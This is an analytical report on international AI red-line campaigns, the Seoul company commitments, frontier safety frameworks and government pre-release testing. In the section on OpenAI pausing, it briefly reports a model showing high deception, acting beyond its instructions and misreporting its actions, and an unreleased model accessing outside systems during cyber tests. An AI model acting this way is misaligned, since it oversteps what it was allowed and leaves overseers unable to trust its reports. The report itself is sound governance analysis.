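# Realistic Intermediate Outcomes for International AI Red-Line Efforts

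## What do red-line campaigners want, and what counts as an intermediate outcome?

In AI governance, a red line is a limit on what AI systems may do, or on what people may use them for, that should hold whatever the benefits of crossing it. Regulators usually weigh a technology's potential harm against its usefulness and set conditions for selling it, but a red line allows no such trade-off. The ban on biological weapons works the same way, and in the last few years scientists, campaigners and some senior UN officials have asked governments to agree on similar bans for AI. The best-known request is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal of September 2025 whose signatories wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026.

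In early December 2026 there is no such agreement. There are company promises, national laws, leaders' declarations and new UN bodies, some of which may count as intermediate outcomes. An intermediate outcome is any agreement, institution, law or practice that moves conduct towards compliance with a red line but falls short of a binding international treaty. The requirement to move conduct is the demanding part of this definition. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017. That is a large change in what leaders talk about, but it doesn't require any developer or government to act differently.

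### Uses, behaviours and capability thresholds

People use the phrase "red line" for several kinds of rule. In the case of biological weapons, a government could forbid people to use an AI system to make one. It could forbid developers to offer a system that will help anyone make one, however they ask. Or it could require developers to measure how much help their models can give, and to add safeguards or halt once that help passes a stated level. These rules apply to different parties and need different kinds of checking.

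A limit on use binds the people and institutions that operate an AI system. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, gives the example of a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI, a principle the US and Chinese presidents endorsed in 2024. A state would breach this ban by giving AI that authority, not by having software capable of ordering a launch, and an outsider could confirm the breach only by examining the state's command system. The site's list of uses also includes social scoring, mass surveillance and weapons that kill without meaningful human control.

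A limit on behaviour applies to the system itself, and so to whoever designs it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, describes it as a constraint that must hold even when a user explicitly instructs the system to cross it. The design therefore has to withstand "jailbreaks", prompts that people write to get round a model's safeguards. The usual example is a ban on AI systems copying themselves without human approval. Some versions also forbid the ability to self-replicate, so a model that could copy itself would break them even if it had never done so. The campaign's site doesn't separate ability from behaviour, and lists "systems capable of replicating" under behaviours.

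A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A developer that reaches the level is in breach only if it carries on without the safeguards. Several companies have included thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are published documents describing what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group promised to set thresholds. The campaign's site quotes OpenAI's framework, under which the company would "halt further development" of a model with critical cyberattack ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Strictly speaking, a threshold of this kind is weaker than a red line, since the dangerous ability becomes acceptable once the conditions are met.

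Developers can more or less apply thresholds today, which is a great practical advantage. One difficulty with behavioural red lines, which the OECD explainer acknowledges, is defining them. The explainer suggests fixing one boundary where conduct is clearly acceptable and another where it is clearly not, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them. This looks feasible for self-replication, since copying involves identifiable actions. It is much harder for "power-seeking", because an AI agent that asks for more computing power to finish a harmless job has, in some sense, sought power. Some proposed limits are even harder to test. In a 2026 speech on the United Nations press site, Secretary-General António Guterres listed among his own red lines that AI must never "strip away dignity".

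The other difficulty is proof. The explainer calls for developers to show in advance that a system will not cross a line, as the operator of a nuclear plant must show a very low probability of failure before switching it on. Its answer to whether the makers of large language models can do this is "probably they cannot". These models are too opaque for anyone to trace reliably why they produce a given output, and a low average error rate is little comfort when attackers search deliberately for the rare prompt that defeats the safeguards. The explainer accepts that developers may therefore have to design different systems. A government that applied this requirement strictly would have to keep today's leading models off its market, and few governments look ready to do that.

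### From the Beijing statement to the Global Call

Scientists had already proposed red lines in March 2024, when participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior researchers from China and the West, issued a statement in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines. The first four rule out systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, that unduly increase their own power, that substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and cause serious financial loss. The fifth rules out systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross the other four, since such deception would make tests for those four lines of little use.

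The scientists also proposed ways to enforce the list. Governments would register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show that their systems stay within the red lines. The short statement leaves words like "unduly" and "substantially" undefined, but a diplomat could start drafting from it.

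The Global Call, eighteen months later, had a far broader coalition and set a deadline, but did not list specific red lines. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 70 organisations and 200 individuals as signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The campaign's site now lists more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations, including Z.ai, a Chinese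 developer of AI models.

Red-line campaigners signed a brief statement calling on governments to reach "an international agreement on red lines for AI" and make those lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They want the lines to be clear and verifiable and to build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, so that all providers of advanced AI are accountable to the same thresholds.

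No national government signed the appeal. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not, according to *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, published at the launch by Transformer, which covers AI policy. The article described the appeal as useful for building consensus but unlikely to change policy much, largely because of American opposition.

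The campaign deliberately left out a list of red lines. Its organisers state on their site that it does not endorse particular red lines and that scientists and diplomats should work them out together. This allows a former president worried about autonomous weapons and a computer scientist worried about self-improving software to sign the same statement, but it also makes the 300 signatures weak evidence of support for any one red line. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA and a lead organiser, conceded part of this in an online discussion after the launch. Segerie agreed that the next step was to push for concrete limits and mentioned having just run a workshop on them.

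The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a later meeting of over 140 people in London. The organisers report that participants at six events in five countries independently raised the same six areas: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This is somewhat encouraging, though the participants had all come to workshops on red lines. Agreeing on an area also falls short of agreeing on a specific red line. For cyberattacks, the campaign's site gives the example of a ban on the uncontrolled release of systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Whether a model crosses that line depends partly on how quickly other people patch, so testing the model alone couldn't settle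 the question.

### The deadline in December 2026

The organisers have been less strict about the deadline than the signed text suggests. Their site outlines a route in which a group of willing states takes up the idea, the UN's new forum on AI governance produces a list in Geneva in July 2026, and by December either the General Assembly passes a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of ministers launches them. The treaty, with its prohibitions, verification and independent oversight body, would come afterwards. So even if governments reached every milestone in the plan, they would end 2026 with only an intermediate outcome and nothing enforceable.

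Governments are behind even that plan. On 24 September 2026, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, a group that convenes meetings on AI safety, issued the organisers' latest joint statement. *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026) recalls the end-2026 deadline and asks governments to open negotiations "now" on international thresholds and on an authority able to verify them, but it names no new date. It also welcomes a call from more than 27 heads of state and government to keep AI under human control, and asks more countries to join that call.

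The statement is also more specific than the original appeal. Its first demand is a limit on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, "until it can be done safely". The organisers wrote that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits on this, and that governments should turn those limits into one common threshold that independent parties verify. They also want outside auditors who choose their own tests and publish the results, prompt public reporting of serious incidents, and an authority whose requirements cover systems that a company runs only internally. A limit that lapses when the work becomes safe is closer to a capability threshold than to a red line. That looks like a sensible retreat, since the companies already have thresholds that governments could start from.

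Nothing since September has closed the gap. On 9 November, President Macron gathered governments and companies in Paris behind a declaration on AI safety, but it contains no shared risk limits, and CeSIA said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). In Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for AI risks (allAfrica, 2026, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*). He wanted it finished within a year, which puts the UN's target in late 2027, and he leaves office this month (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). Even on autonomous weapons, which states have discussed for much longer, they missed a 2026 target and gave themselves until 2028 (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). An enforceable agreement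 on AI red lines by 31 December is practically out of reach.

### From political statement to treaty

Commitments between governments vary in legal force. The weakest is the political statement, in which leaders declare what they favour. The Barbados summit produced one that urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries but does not oblige them to.

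Soft law is a written commitment that is not legally binding, such as a declaration, code or guideline. A political statement starts to become soft law once it describes conduct that others can hold the signatories to. For example, in 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation that calls for prohibiting AI systems for social scoring and mass surveillance. Because the recommendation isn't binding, a state that runs such a system goes back on its commitment without breaking the law.

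Domestic law is binding and enforced by courts and regulators, but only within a jurisdiction. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans certain uses of AI in all member countries. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but they usually have to write it into their own law before it applies to companies. One AI treaty already exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not set the kind of capability limits the Beijing scientists had in mind.

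Outcomes further along this range are not always better. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention are both legally binding, but they offer very different assurance because only the latter has an inspectorate. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. A national statute with inspectors and fines may restrain an AI developer more than a treaty without them.

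### Five questions, and an invented pledge

A better way to compare instruments is to ask the same five questions about each one. Suppose ten governments meet at a summit and sign a one-sentence statement: "We will not allow the release of AI systems that can copy themselves to other computers without human approval."

1. Whom does it bind? The ten governments, and only in honour. No company signed. If the developers closest to building such a system work in an eleventh country, the pledge reaches none of them.

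2. What must they do or refrain from? The operative word is "release". A company could build the system and run it on its own machines for a year, and its government would have kept the pledge. "Can" is slippery too. Does a model count if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, with researchers helping it along?

3. Who can check? Nobody outside the company has a right to. Governments could read whatever test results the company publishes, from tests that the company chose and ran. Verification means that someone other than the party making a commitment can establish whether that party is keeping it, and the pledge provides for none.

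4. What follows a breach? Perhaps some criticism from the other nine. There is no fine, no loss of market access and no duty to withdraw the model.

5. How easily can a party withdraw? A minister could announce it at a press conference. More likely, a new government would just stop mentioning the pledge, which is harder for anyone to notice.

Now suppose one of the ten countries passes a law requiring developers to submit a model to the national safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, before selling it there. The institute publishes a definition of self-copying and a test for it. Selling a model that fails the test brings a heavy fine. Repealing the law takes a vote in parliament, so withdrawing would be slow and public. Nothing has changed in the other nine countries, and even in the country that passed the law, it doesn't cover a company that only uses its model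 in-house.

The original pledge counts as an intermediate outcome if ministers drafted the law to honour it, because a non-binding pledge then changed what developers do. If the government was already preparing the bill, the pledge had no effect in that country.

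## Do the Seoul company commitments create shared thresholds?

The closest thing to an international agreement on capability thresholds is a set of promises by companies. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Each developer promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks, and not to build or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The second promise reads much like a red line, but each company sets its own thresholds, and two and a half years later the companies' thresholds still differ in important ways.

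### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four set out how the thresholds work. A company first assesses the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It decides which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", sets thresholds for those risks, explains how it chose the thresholds, and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It then tests its models against the thresholds and monitors how close the models are to crossing them.

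The company must also describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds. These might be changes to the model's behaviour or tighter security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. When a model's risks reach a threshold, the company continues only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below it. "In the extreme", where no safeguards can achieve this, the company does not develop or deploy the model.

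Since the final judgement concerns the risk left after safeguards, two companies with equally capable models could reach opposite decisions without either violating the commitments. To check a decision, an outsider would need to know how dangerous the model is, how well the safeguards work and how much risk the company tolerates, and all of that information comes from the company. Home governments have input on the thresholds only "as appropriate". The text also says that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but doesn't assign anyone to make that assessment.

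It also allows for change. Because the science is young, companies' approaches "may evolve", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons.

Nine of the original sixteen signatories are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, from China. The UK government added further signatories to its official web page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, covers twenty companies in its running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The four additions are 01.AI and Minimax from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States.

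### What governments promised

Governments made a separate, much looser promise the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, called this a first step in a wider push for global standards.

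The ministers named two kinds of dangerous ability. One was meaningful help for non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was an ability or tendency to evade human oversight, including by replicating without human permission. Both resemble lines that the scientists in Beijing had proposed two months earlier. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported.

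The Seoul commitments have not produced a common threshold. For now, the only thresholds are those the companies have set themselves, and the organisers of the Global Call were still asking for a common one in September 2026.

### One trial, three frameworks

Most of the frameworks cover biological weapons, so they are a good place to look for agreement. Suppose a developer recruits two groups of people who have biology degrees but no experience with weapons. One group works with textbooks and a search engine, and the other also has a new AI model. The group with the model gets much further in working out how to produce a known pathogen.

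What happens next depends on which company owns the model. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI began rewriting it in the summer of 2026. For Google DeepMind, the table uses version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes it. The table includes Zhipu as a Chinese signatory, though Zhipu had not published a framework by December 2025.

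| Company | Level the model reaches | Starting point for measuring its help | What the company has said will follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The lower of two weapons thresholds, if the help extends to deploying a weapon | None stated at this level | Maintain or improve the safeguards it already uses |
| OpenAI | "High", the lower of two levels | Tools available in 2021 | Extra safeguards, or no release |
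| Google DeepMind | Its single critical level, if the help counts as "uplift in reference scenarios" | "Widely available" models | A written safety case, with safeguards to suit the model |
| Zhipu | None | None | Nothing |

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar thresholds. Both concern people with only a basic technical background and weapons that already exist. OpenAI's High threshold covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to such people in creating known biological or chemical threats, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's covers creating or obtaining a weapon and also deploying it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped people grow a pathogen but not spread it would meet OpenAI's threshold but might not meet Anthropic's.

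The starting points could make a bigger difference. If another developer had already released a free model that gave novices the same help, OpenAI would still rate its own model High, because it measures from 2021. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind assesses its critical levels relative to widely available models, so it could conclude that its model adds little and stays below the threshold. The two companies could therefore reach different conclusions from the same trial, and DeepMind's threshold would become easier to stay under as free models became more dangerous.

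The consequences of crossing a threshold also vary by company. Anthropic makes a fairly concrete promise to keep its "ASL-3" protections, which include automatic filters that block dangerous requests, special access for vetted users, and a continuing search for jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, describes OpenAI thresholds that trigger extra safeguards or a refusal to release. But Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" for High models without explicitly committing to them. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, but OpenAI's leaders make the decision and can do so without the group if necessary. Google DeepMind likewise describes measures that its response "may include".

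Anthropic's higher threshold is more worrying because it covers a model that could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Without the model, the team would need one of the few hundred leading specialists in the field. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to misuse or steal it, but it doesn't commit to meeting that standard alone. It commits only to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers about the most likely threats.

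The companies also disagree on how much harm is too much. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, xAI's threshold for misuse was more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, at least a hundred times xAI's dollar threshold.

### How many companies kept the promise?

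Publishing a framework was the simplest part of the commitments, and the companies had until the French summit to do it. By December 2025, ten months after that deadline, METR listed twelve of the twenty signatories as having published one. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu).

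Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the quality of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it organises its decisions. Two researchers gave the initial scores, from 0 to 100%, and two others checked them for consistency. Firm promises were scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

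The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a lot of the shortfall isn't due to immature science.

The benchmark is deliberately ambitious and differs from the Seoul text, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its promises. The researchers scored documents rather than conduct, and they used the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded its 2026 rewrite. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which may have affected G42's third-place ranking.

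Some of the individual criteria are more informative because they match particular Seoul promises. The most important is the promise to stop if safeguards prove inadequate. The highest score on this was 50%, which four companies received, including xAI, whose framework says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. The other eight got 25% or less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve published policies, found that they do set conditions for halting development and deployment. The two findings are compatible, since a framework can describe when a company would stop without firmly committing it to stop. Still, most of the published frameworks leave this promise vague.

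The companies also left out most of the explanations that the Seoul text requires. No company documented a process for deciding how much risk to accept, and none set a numerical requirement for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreak attempts.

Companies' record on an earlier set of promises was somewhat better, at least among the leaders. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on pledges made to the US government, starting in July 2023. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe frontier development, all scored at least 66%, while the other ten averaged 40.7%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with SaferAI's because the pledges were different, but they suggest that a voluntary scheme works least well on companies outside the leading group.

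### Promises that depend on competitors

The Seoul text makes no exception based on what other companies do, but several company frameworks now include one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced stronger requirements for sufficiently reducing a risk. AiNews reported that the same revision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Unlike version 2.0, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only when a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a second model with the same ability might not cross it.

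Anthropic has gone furthest. In its 2025 policy, the company already said it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, though it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old rule required the company to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

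Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Frontier Model Forum similarly worries that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when its competitors use weaker safeguards.

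A pause by one company may achieve little if an equally dangerous model appears elsewhere a month later. But every developer can make this argument, and if they all do, none of them has to stop. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure their risks against one another, a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. In that sense the companies' thresholds are connected, but mostly in a way that weakens them.

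Anthropic's new policy tries to partly counteract this. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. It will also try to adopt a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is similar. These are real commitments, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. Competitors would have to demonstrate their safety work convincingly, and few have promised to.

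The rewrite did not weaken everything, and its reporting rules provide more scrutiny than most companies offer. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added public reports on the overall risk from its models. Anthropic must publish these every three to six months. If Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

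The new policy is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks stay above the threshold. Anthropic could reply that the text allows approaches to evolve, and that it explained the change publicly. It could also define its threshold as the extra risk that its own model adds, because the Seoul text lets companies use whatever risk factors they think relevant. Both replies seem technically sound, which suggests that the text rules out very little. Anthropic's reports must also explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, a calculation that a red line is meant to exclude.

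Other companies loosened their frameworks with less explanation. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework described the biological threshold in terms of specific laboratory protocols and self-replicating agents. Version 3.0 replaced these details with uplift in reference scenarios and removed a numerical example from the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

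xAI's case looks worse. In February 2025 it published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. The researchers don't establish that xAI removed them because Grok 4 had crossed them. But others can't rely on a threshold that a company can delete a month after crossing it.

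A company can loosen a threshold in good faith. Anthropic's first policy treated an AI system's ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, five months after Seoul, the company made this ability a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not justify the stronger safeguards. That conclusion may well be correct. But the change meant that self-replication, one of the most popular candidates for a red line, no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards at one of the most safety-minded companies, and no one outside Anthropic had to agree to it.

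### When OpenAI stopped

The strongest evidence that internal limits can constrain a company comes from OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of its framework's two levels, whereas earlier models had reached only "High". eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened safeguards.

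This is roughly what the framework prescribes at the Critical level. But it is an imperfect test of the framework, because an unreleased model had just accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing, and OpenAI might have paused after that whatever the framework required. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the framework while applying the existing one.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had described the model as state of the art in areas including software engineering and science, so shelving it presumably had a real commercial cost. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said Astra showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Astra reportedly did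 worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

The decision is evidence against the cynical view that companies never let safety tests delay a product. It is weaker evidence for shared thresholds. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not deception. Astra therefore seems to have failed an internal standard that outsiders could not have read in advance. A competitor whose model got identical results would have had no duty to shelve it, and might not have run the same tests.

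### The five questions

1. Whom do the commitments bind? Twenty companies, and only by reputation. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, had not signed when Stelling and colleagues checked. The governments that announced the commitments took on no duty to enforce them.

2. What must the companies do? Publish a framework, test models, apply safeguards and, as a last resort, stop. Each decides for itself what level of risk requires any of this.

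3. Who can check? The text gives nobody a right to inspect. It requires companies to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their risks, "if at all". Some companies have volunteered for more. G42 promises yearly external audits, while Anthropic commissions a roughly yearly review of whether it followed its procedures, though not of whether the results were safe. Anthropic also requires outside review of its risk reports in some cases, including when it heavily redacts a report on models that can automate AI research. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

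4. What follows a breach? Nothing in the commitments themselves. The six companies that published no framework stayed on the list of signatories. When xAI released Grok 4 without the test results that its framework had promised, the penalty was criticism. Laws in California and the European Union now attach some legal consequences to frameworks, but they apply through those laws and not through Seoul.

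5. How easily can a company withdraw? It only has to publish a new version. Anthropic issued five between 24 February and 8 July 2026, with a public record of the changes in each. Most were small, and the company deserves credit for the record, but at no point did it need another signatory's consent.

### What a common definition would add

The Seoul commitments have produced a shared procedure, but the thresholds themselves can hardly be called shared. Most of the leading developers now name dangerous capabilities, test for them and link the results to safeguards, and a government can compare their documents or base a law on them. However, the same trial result can put a model above one company's threshold and below another's, and any company can change its threshold.

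The twenty companies haven't converged on one definition of catastrophic risk, and definitions may differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which exists alongside its Preparedness Framework to satisfy legal requirements, states that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

A common definition of help with biological weapons would have to specify who counts as a novice, which tasks the novice must complete, what tools the comparison group has, and how large an improvement is substantial. If those points were fixed, the trial described above would produce the same result whichever company ran it. A company could not gain an advantage by choosing an easier baseline, and the others would see any attempt to loosen the definition. Anthropic's conditional promises would also be more likely to take effect, because competitors could demonstrate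 their safety in terms that Anthropic had already accepted.

Both companies say they support more common standards. Anthropic's policy favours having third parties decide which safety arguments are adequate and having countries harmonise their standards of evidence. OpenAI says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards and advocate for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. These statements are easy to make, but governments can hold the companies to them.

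Not every threshold is ready for a common definition. Anthropic has revised its definition of automated AI research twice since February 2026 and admits that the threshold has been difficult to define, so a common version agreed today would probably be out of date within months. Tests also become outdated. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, partly because they could miss new risks. Biological help to novices is a much better starting point. Two leading developers already define it in similar terms, and ministers from 27 countries named a similar risk in 2024.

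The need for secrecy complicates shared thresholds, because a detailed public test for weapons-making could help someone make a weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic handled this under its earlier policy by keeping a list of worrying capabilities and sharing it only with selected organisations. Governments could likewise publish the definition and keep the test materials confidential.

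They would still have to decide who runs the test. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold, and favours thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. A common definition would make such underestimates easier to spot, but only if someone outside the company could also test the model.

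## What does cooperation among AI safety institutes secure?

If every company tests its own models against a threshold, the public has to trust the company's tests. Several governments now have safety institutes whose engineers and scientists could do this testing instead. They give a model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, and look for ways around its safeguards.

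Britain founded the first institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Its American counterpart is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency.

### Access before release

The institutes want to test models before release, because a government that first sees a model on launch day can only describe a risk the public already faces. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two unreleased models, as NIST describes in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In both cases the testers had only "a limited period of pre-deployment access", and limited time forces testers to choose which risks to examine.

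The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Those versions are valuable because when a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn very little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusal.

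In the United States, access depends on negotiated agreements rather than a legal duty. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships now reflect "updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding. These memoranda usually record what both sides intend but give neither side many grounds to sue. Their terms can also change with the government. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios also reported that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models, which would be much stronger.

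Developers at first gave the British institute access to their models voluntarily. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, November 2024) reported that the UK government seemed to be leaning away from a law that would make developers hand over their models. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers over testing because it also enforces the AI Act.

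Access to government expertise gives companies a reason to cooperate without a legal order. In 2024 the American institute set up a taskforce with partners including the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency to test models for nuclear, biological, cyber and other risks. Few developers could hire that expertise themselves, and some of the relevant knowledge is presumably secret.

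### From "safety" to "measurement"

NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* records that the institutes' network began in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the United States as chair. In their mission statement, the members promised to work towards a "common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations". They also agreed that risk assessments should meet six criteria, including transparency and reproducibility. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content such as fake images, rather than on weapons or loss of control.

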